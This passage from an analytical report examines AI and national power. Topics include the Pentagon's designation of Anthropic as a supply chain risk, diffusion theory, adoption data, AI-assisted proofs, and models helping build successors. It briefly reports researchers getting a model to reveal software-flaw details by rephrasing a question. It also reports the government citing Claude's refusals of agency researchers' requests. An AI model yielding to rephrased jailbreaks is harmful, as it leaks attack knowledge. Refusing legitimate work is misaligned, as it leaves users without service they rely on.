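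Anthropic may also have received military money outside the contract. Maven is Palantir's product, for example, so some of what the Pentagon paid for Claude may have gone through Palantir. Still, the sums suggest that other customers and investors had largely financed the model the Pentagon was using.

Anthropic says that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and harmed its reputation. It made this estimate during a lawsuit in which a large figure helps its case. If the estimate is even roughly right, the government's influence over who else buys Claude matters much more to Anthropic than the government's own purchases did.

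### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a request from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to drop those limits.

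Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Hegseth announced the decision the day before the Iran war began, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* notes that he made the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The Pentagon went on to use Anthropic's models to support operations in that war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

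The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of the company, in violation of its right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

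According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the first statute requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, but the appeals court held that the second does not, so even a well-meaning supplier can be a risk. As evidence, the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a potential operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused requests during a real operation.

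*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is more critical. It points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

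On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and a week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief in its support. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation stands. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses at the centre of the original talks.

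### How much the Pentagon valued access

The Pentagon gave up Claude, which it was using in a war, because it would not accept limits on the model. One explanation is that it could replace Claude fairly easily. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers' models. The move took a little over three months, and the Pentagon said it would no longer depend on a single provider. If the two-thirds figure is accurate, Claude's particular strengths were worth less to the Pentagon than freedom from Anthropic's terms, at least for that work. But because the Pentagon replaced Claude with other frontier models, its choice is evidence about the value of one supplier and only weak evidence about the value of frontier AI as a whole.

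The Pentagon may also have cared mainly about reliability. An office can tolerate software that occasionally refuses a request, but a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know beforehand that it will work. By that reasoning, a slightly weaker model without restrictions can be worth more to an army than a stronger one with them.

It is also possible that nobody weighed the value of access very carefully. Lin's ruling suggests the decision was meant to punish the company, and the former officials argue that the Pentagon made it first and found reasons afterwards. They are supporting Anthropic in a lawsuit, but the determination came four days after the announcement, which fits their account.

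Mythos is an exception to the ban. Michael said in May that its ability to find and repair software flaws made it "a separate national security moment", which the government as a whole was handling. By June, the NSA, which is part of the same department, was reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations. The ban thus stayed in force where other companies offered something similar, but not where Anthropic had a clear lead. A buyer would behave this way if strategic value came mostly from being ahead.

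### Small payments and large benefits

Frontier models could be important to national power even though the contract is small, because competition and the cost of inference hold prices down, however much the buyer gains. At $168 a run, $200 million would pay for about 1.2 million attempts on a network like Zero Energy. An intelligence agency could run thousands of attempts without visibly changing any developer's revenue.

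The Pentagon agreed to the contract in July 2025, nine months before any model had completed even AISI's easier simulation. Governments usually set budgets well in advance and try new technology on a small scale first, so their spending can lag behind a capability that changes this quickly. Low spending in 2025 is therefore better evidence of what officials expected from the models then than of what the models can do for them now. It is still some evidence about the models' strategic value, because the Pentagon could easily have afforded more, and a government convinced that AI would soon decide wars would probably have spent more.

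States also benefit without buying anything. AI companies told the US government about the weaknesses in encryption, so it could start protecting its networks without paying for the research. AISI was able to test OpenAI's models with their safeguards off, which showed the British government what the models can do in attackers' hands. According to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said her agency was "with the labs" and that this gave it a privileged view of the technology. Governments can also compel companies. The US Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the president make firms put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders.

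Strategic value is largely relative, so a state can also gain by denying a model to others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly gotten Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the problem minor and said that rival models could produce the same information. The shutdown was temporary, and by August business customers were using Mythos 5 to scan their code.

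An order like that costs the government almost nothing up front, but it harms others. Roytburg quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who expected developers to hesitate over new releases and foreign customers to look for suppliers in their own countries. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, objected that companies were using the same models to find flaws in their own code, so taking them offline hurt defenders as well as attackers.

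## The argument that wide use, not the best model, makes a country strong

The temporary shutdown of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 also cut off American companies, which is a poor trade if a country gets its strength mainly from using a technology widely at home. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a study of how industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. He concludes that inventing a technology mattered less than spreading it through the whole economy. If the same holds for AI, a country whose firms and hospitals make good use of last year's model could end up stronger than one with a better model that few people use.

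### How a technology turns into national power

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most sectors, and gain value from other inventions built around them. In a podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding gave electric cars as a counterexample, because AI will change how companies design and build them but better electric cars do little for AI. Patent citations give a rough early sign of which technologies are general-purpose. Machine-learning patents are cited in a much wider range of fields than biotechnology patents.

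A general-purpose technology raises productivity, or output per hour of work, only as firms in many sectors adopt it and change how they work. When factories first adopted electricity, owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, and they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own power supply and owners could rearrange the whole factory.

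How quickly firms make such changes depends on skills and institutions. Universities, technical schools and engineering associations turn know-how into standard practice that an average engineer can apply, so Ding puts more weight on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors. Over decades, the country that spreads the technology furthest gets the fastest productivity growth, and a richer country can spend more, including on its armed forces. Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity's military effects in *Engines of Power* (2023). They expect the military effects of a general-purpose technology to be broad and delayed, and to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in that technology.

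The standard explanation is that countries rise by dominating innovation in a new, fast-growing industry. Someone who believes this would judge the AI contest by counting leading developers, top models and patents, while someone who agrees with Ding would look at how many firms outside the technology industry use AI well.

### Britain, America, Japan and the Soviet Union

France also produced many of the major breakthroughs of the first industrial revolution, but Ding argues that Britain had the advantage because more of its ordinary workers and engineers understood applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913, the United States still sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, so it was not at the scientific frontier. It overtook Britain anyway, and Ding argues that this was because it trained a wider base of mechanical engineers.

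Japan is the most useful case, because the two explanations predict different outcomes for it. By the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and were also very strong in cars and semiconductor components. Japan's productivity rose from around 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it at one point. But Japan never overtook the United States, as it should have if dominance in leading industries were decisive. Ding's explanation is that Japan was slower to put computers to work in the rest of its economy, especially in services. Its education ministry tried to control the software engineering curriculum from the centre, and strict immigration rules kept out foreign programmers. American universities set their own courses, and American firms hired software engineers from all over the world.

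The Soviet Union had a similar problem. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. It had launched the first satellite, but the United States built an industry on satellites. Soviet planners could order factories to meet production targets, but small and medium-sized firms had little reason of their own to adopt new methods.

These are only a few cases, and the countries differed in many ways besides their engineers. Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s and its ageing population could also explain why it stopped catching up. Ding does cite some statistical research in which measures of diffusion, such as the number of books published on a technical subject, predict long-run productivity growth better than patents or research spending do. However, all of this evidence concerns changes that took decades, so it is of little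 help in judging a contest that a sudden jump in capability might settle in a few years.

The frontier still matters under this theory, because a country has to be close enough to it to know what to adopt. Ding claims that no single country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, gives the example of Britain's largely failed attempt to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating.

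### Why adoption may take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new AI methods from the building of applications and from people's decisions to use them. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an application, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Inventions can come suddenly, but their economic effects follow only after applications are built and widely used.

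AI adoption is slow partly because mistakes can do serious harm in the places where AI could matter most. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the sepsis first. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

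Learning from practice is also slow in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving in harder conditions, but safety concerns kept each round small, and the process took more than two decades. In offices, much of what an AI system would need to know is not written down, and firms may not want to share the rest.

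Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to have transformative effects, but over decades. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their essay can't settle what AI will do for armed forces.

Supporters of this argument cite figures from August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percent, which implies that people were about 25 percent more productive during the hours when they used AI. At that rate, raising output per hour by 10 percent across the economy would require AI in 40 percent of all work hours. Better models could raise the gain per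 hour, but the total gain would still depend heavily on how many hours people used AI.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. After two years of fast progress, they still think that human and organisational change will limit the speed of social transformation. They add that these limits are not fixed. AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so a government that wants the benefits should ask whether it can speed up testing without making it less safe. This fits well with Ding's theory, which attributes differences between countries to differences in their institutions.

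### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Several organisations measure AI use, and they count different things. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports its latest figures. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work, most recently in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in 147 countries who use generative AI. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026), a post for a research centre at Georgetown University's law school, gives Microsoft's results.

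The Business Standard column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites the results of a survey in which the accounting firm PwC asked workers around the world how they use AI. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries about whether AI contributes to their companies' operating profits.

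| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Fortune, December 2026 | US businesses that use AI | About 25%, and more than 60% in computing and publishing |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work | 53% at least a few times a year, 16% daily |
| PwC, in Business Standard, August 2026 | Workers worldwide | 14% use generative AI daily, 6% use agents |
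| Microsoft, in Culbreth, first quarter of 2026 | Working-age people who use generative AI | United States 31.3% (21st), United Arab Emirates 70.1% |
| McKinsey, in Arab News, 2026 | Respondents who say AI adds to operating profit | 37% |

The Census Bureau counts a business that uses AI for one small task the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. Its figure is probably lower than Gallup's because most American firms are small, and a large firm with thousands of users counts only once. Microsoft's ranking measures how many people use AI, but not how much they use it or what for. The most relevant numbers for Ding's theory are probably the share of employees who use AI daily and the share of companies that see a profit from it, both of which are well below half.

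Productivity statistics do not yet show a clear effect from AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Investment, the business cycle and other factors also affect this figure, so a modest contribution from AI would be hard to detect. If AI's share of work hours grew by one percentage point a year, a 25 percent productivity gain in those hours would add only a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

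In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, but that increase comes from spending on AI rather than from using it.

Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a long delay between invention and results. Electricity had little visible effect on American productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. But today's productivity figures would look much the same if AI were never going to raise productivity much, so they are weak evidence that a boom is coming.

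### China's plans to apply AI and America's race to the frontier

Many writers say that the United States is racing to build the most capable AI while China concentrates on using it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy settled on reaching artificial general intelligence before China, mainly by controlling advanced chips. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, from January 2025, was mostly a set of controls on chips and model weights, despite its name. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. Ding thinks American policy puts too much effort into keeping technology in the country. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is training for a sprint when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon."

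China's government has promoted AI applications since at least 2017, when its national AI plan covered self-driving vehicles and better railways. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, by the blogger abundanist, gives the targets of its more recent "AI Plus" plan as 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A country could reach such targets without much change in how people work, depending on what the government counts as adoption.

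Culbreth mentions shops where customers pay by smiling at a camera, and a traffic system in Hangzhou that reportedly detects 92 percent of incidents and has raised traffic speeds by 15 percent. Neither needs a frontier language model. Culbreth also quotes a Chinese foreign ministry initiative on international cooperation that puts public services and quality of life first, but the initiative is better evidence of how China presents its policy abroad than of what it does at home.

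The contrast between the two countries is much less neat than this suggests. Chinese developers compete hard at the frontier and are only months behind it. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 essay republished by Kritik Bakış, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman leave open whether China is racing at all, and note that Chinese institutions may be acting differently from one another.

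American policy also has goals beyond building the best model. According to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted by the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026), whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre list five races between the United States and China, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security agencies.

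Observers also disagree about which country is better at spreading technology. Ding says China has a "diffusion deficit." In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29. China was also well behind in the use of cloud computing and industrial software, and had fewer than half as many AI papers co-written by university and company researchers. By contrast, the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

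Both could be partly right. A state can install AI in a port or a power grid by decree, but small firms need their own reasons and their own engineers to adopt it, and that is where the Soviet Union failed. Ding's university figures are also several years old, and Chinese universities may have caught up since. Culbreth reports only the American and Emirati figures from Microsoft's ranking, and a low American rank does not show that China ranks higher.

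The two countries also compete over which systems other countries adopt. Masoud cites a RAND analysis in which China's share of the global market for language models rose from about 3 percent to about 13 percent after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. China gained most in developing countries and in countries with which it has closer ties.

How much this matters depends on how easily others can copy a frontier model. If copying is easy, Masoud argues, the advantage goes to the country that fits AI into its companies and government fastest. If copying is hard because chips and data centres are scarce, the countries that control them can decide who gets AI and on what terms. Diffusion matters in both cases, but it gives the leader much control over other countries only when copying is hard.

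### Whether consumer products count

Ding's theory gives no special role to chatbots. A country benefits when its workers produce more, but most people use AI to replace a search engine or, if they are heavy users, as a companion, according to the Business Standard column. Finding a recipe faster helps the person but adds almost nothing to national output. By August 2024, 40 percent of adults had used generative AI, but it took up only a few percent of work hours. This gap gives reason to doubt that wide consumer use raises output much.

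Culbreth's case for spreading AI among consumers is mainly political. Americans hear a lot about AI's possible harms, including job losses, higher electricity bills and cheating in schools, and legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to pause data centre construction. He argues that if people also saw AI make their lives easier, they could weigh these harms against the benefits, and a one-sided backlash would be less likely to slow American developers. His proposals include tax credits for companies that build AI into everyday products, government partnerships with AI laboratories on drug discovery, and an AI system that helps people file their taxes.

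Most of these proposals have little to do with selling chatbot subscriptions. A good tax assistant would save people hours of paperwork, and faster drug discovery could bring large gains, while paying by smiling saves a few seconds. Culbreth offers no evidence that people who use more AI become more willing to accept a data centre nearby, and they might use it every day and still object to the noise.

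Consumer use might also help the economy by teaching people to work with AI. Ding told The New Bazaar that the skills needed to adopt AI might turn out to include communicating with it as well as engineering. A person who learns at home to give AI a task and check the result can do the same with invoices at work. Brockman has the same hope for ChatGPT's users. But so far, many more employees have tried AI than use it daily, so familiarity alone does not seem to change how people work. Companies still have to reorganise the work, which a consumer product can't do for them.

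### Attackers need only one team

The most serious objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that a few people may be able to use the technology to great effect. Ding acknowledged this in 2024, when he said that his critics in American national security circles mainly reply that they expect AI to improve itself very quickly and give one country something like a hundred million programmers for cyberattacks. He did not claim to have refuted this. He thinks the debate needs both his own reasoning from the history of similar technologies and his critics' reasoning from what they see inside AI laboratories.

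Since then, AISI's test on a hardened network has strengthened the critics' case on cyberattacks. An intelligence agency that wants to break into a rival's network needs one team and one capable model, whether or not its country's small businesses have adopted AI. Similarly, a country could become a nuclear power without spreading nuclear technology through its economy.

Defence is different because fixes have to reach users, as the Firefox test showed. Replacing weak encryption across government networks is also slow and depends on the ordinary engineers whom Ding considers most important. A country that relies on AI everywhere gives attackers more targets. A lead in frontier AI therefore helps attackers most in cyber operations, while defenders need the broad competence Ding describes.

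A country that adopts AI widely may also depend on another country's models and chips, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June. Open-weight models protect against that risk, but running them for a whole economy takes a lot of computing power, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Electricity was different because a country that had built its own power stations could keep using them whatever foreign inventors did.

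### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

An AI agent may be able to do part of the work of reorganizing a firm around it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It can write the software that connects a new system to a firm's old records, identify steps in a process that could be cut, and teach the staff to use the result. If it can do this well, it would reduce the shortage of skilled people that is central to Ding's explanation of why countries differ, because a small firm without an engineer could rent an agent instead.

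Ding expects the process to remain slow and messy because people will still have to monitor and deploy AI systems, and organisations will still have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a system cannot learn what nobody has written down. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. A software test is therefore easier to automate than the decision about which product a company should make next.

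The high adoption rate in computing firms fits both views. It could be an early sign of how fast AI will spread once agents can install it. It could also mean that AI has spread first where work was already digital and mistakes were easy to correct, in which case hospitals and building firms will take much longer to adopt it. PwC's finding that only 6 percent of workers use agents suggests that most firms have not yet tried the tools that could speed up adoption.

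The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slow early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because slow and fast technologies can look alike in their early years. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor think it improves through repeated real-world use, while those who expect a sudden change imagine a laboratory building a vastly more capable system largely on its own.

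Another RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead in artificial general intelligence turns into lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. This outcome would be the hardest to reconcile with Ding's theory. It would require the leader to put its AI to work at home much faster than rivals could copy it. Rivals have so far caught up within months, while firms have taken years to change how they work, so adoption would have to become far quicker.

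## Scientific results and the automation of AI research

Firms may take years to reorganise around AI, but mathematicians can use a new result almost at once because a computer can check a proof within a day or so. In 2026 AI settled several mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. Developers are also applying these skills to their own research, hoping that each model will help to build a better one.

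### Three mathematical results

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed that every input for which the function equals 0, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly one half. If he was right, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. It did prove something new about the zeta function, which Anthropic described as an unintended byproduct. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

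Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting in 1969. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge devised a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and warned that his own description of them "might make zero sense".

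The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the famous one, so members of the Lean community also compared the file's statement with the standard one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The next day they certified both the statement and the proof.

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication concerns how many arithmetic steps it takes to multiply two large square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and n columns. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that AI has now proved it is exactly 2.25. When n doubles,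 the schoolbook method takes eight times as many steps and the best possible method about 4.8 times as many. OpenAI published the faster method in October and, in November, the proof that no method can beat it.

On 4 December OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In 1982 Michael Freedman showed that any lookalike of the four-dimensional sphere can be stretched and bent into the real one without tearing. The conjecture was that this can always be done smoothly, without creases or corners. OpenAI's model disproved it by constructing lookalikes that cannot be smoothly deformed into the real sphere. John Milnor had found such "exotic" spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but the four-dimensional case had remained open.

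IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* describes two approaches in the six papers, which total about 465 pages. One uses Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots, and the other uses the mathematics of physical fields. The Lean proof follows the second approach. It covers the central claim that the conjecture is false, but not some further claims, such as the existence of infinitely many different exotic spheres. OpenAI warned that the results it had not translated into Lean might contain problems.

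MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not released the model behind these papers. At least two of the three results therefore came from models the public could not use.

Neither company seems to have been far ahead of the other. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), Nature learned that Alpöge had obtained results similar to OpenAI's on the Poincaré conjecture and had chosen not to publish them. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* mentions that in October, before Alpöge's proof, OpenAI had published progress towards the Riemann hypothesis and solutions to hundreds of other problems.

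### Who gains from a proof

A proof that anyone can download earns an AI developer very little. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling the Riemann hypothesis, but its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from a "pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge will get the money. Anthropic took in that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion.

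The result mainly benefits other mathematicians, because many theorems depend on the Riemann hypothesis, or on a broader version that Alpöge also proved, and all of them are now settled. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

A practical improvement in matrix multiplication would probably be more useful, because matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The new method improves the exponent, which only describes how the work grows as the matrices get larger. The methods that held earlier records needed so much extra work that they would be faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses. Unless the new method needs much less extra work, it will not reduce anyone's computing costs.

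Scientific results benefit developers indirectly. Alpöge released his proof in the same week that Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false. Whatever the reason for the timing, the proof was evidence of ability that investors could grasp without understanding a benchmark. Such results probably also help developers recruit talented researchers, who are worth a lot to them. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its revenue of $6.6 million per employee to its concentration of research talent.

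Credit for scientific results matters enough to cause disputes. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on how certain equations for fluids can break down. The same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns such equations. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

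The mathematical ability that produces a proof may be worth more to a state than the proof itself, since similar skill helped Claude find the weakness in the HAWK signature scheme.

### A drug takes longer

The path from AI to a usable product can be much slower, as with rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that Insilico Medicine found with AI. In September 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, a large test that is usually the last before regulators decide whether to approve a drug. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

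A better model can't do much to shorten that wait, because doctors have to give the drug to patients and see what happens. But Insilico would have an advantage that Anthropic doesn't have with its proof, since a drug company can usually charge for a patented drug for years.

### How a model helps to build the next one

AI research is an unusual science because the developer that makes the tool also uses it and owns the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, keep thousands of chips running and monitor training. Researchers choose experiments and interpret the results.

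Claude already does much of the engineering. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the one that caused the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days.

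Claude can also run experiments when a person has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But this test fixes the goal and the measure of success, and researchers often have to choose both.

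In a harder test, closer to real research, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

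Models are still weakest at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked various models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which had been shown how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this is evidence that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

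OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely heavily on AI. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI use rose from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the final jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's own research benefited from the model before any customer did.

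### Anthropic's plan to "close the loop"

In the prospectus for its share sale, filed in October 2026, Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" for the process in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Thezvi, in a close reading of the document, calls this the core of Anthropic's business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

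The economic reasoning involves what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, discoveries that let it do the same training with less computing power. In a video for investors, which Willison transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained that if a model takes 100 units of computing to train, a fourfold multiplier would cut that to 25, or let the company use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers compound, so two fourfold discoveries would be worth a factor of 16. Brown expects Claude eventually to find such multipliers on its own.

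According to the prospectus figures reported by Mint, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution". It is also unclear how much of the code was used unchanged. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming agent, so the figures also serve as advertising.

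Code volume is a poor measure of research speed. In June Anthropic reported that the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If the two figures measured the same thing, output per engineer would have grown more than fivefold in a single quarter. Part of the difference may be that a few very heavy users raise the average without changing what is typical. A better indicator is a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median person reported getting about 4 times as much done with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

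Anthropic later amended its filing to say that it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, according to the company, none of its current models has been found to cross the threshold. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations immediately.

### What Google DeepMind measured

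Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month as Anthropic's prospectus, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. The same source reported that the share of proposed code changes that staff had handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 to 11.9 percent between April and September, with people still having a part in the rest.

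The company also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. It could be chance, or it could be a moderate speed-up that is still too recent to show clearly. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power. Its wider assessment rested partly on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists.

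Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more confident at the end of November. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that, in the same interview, he also credited investments the company had made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change.

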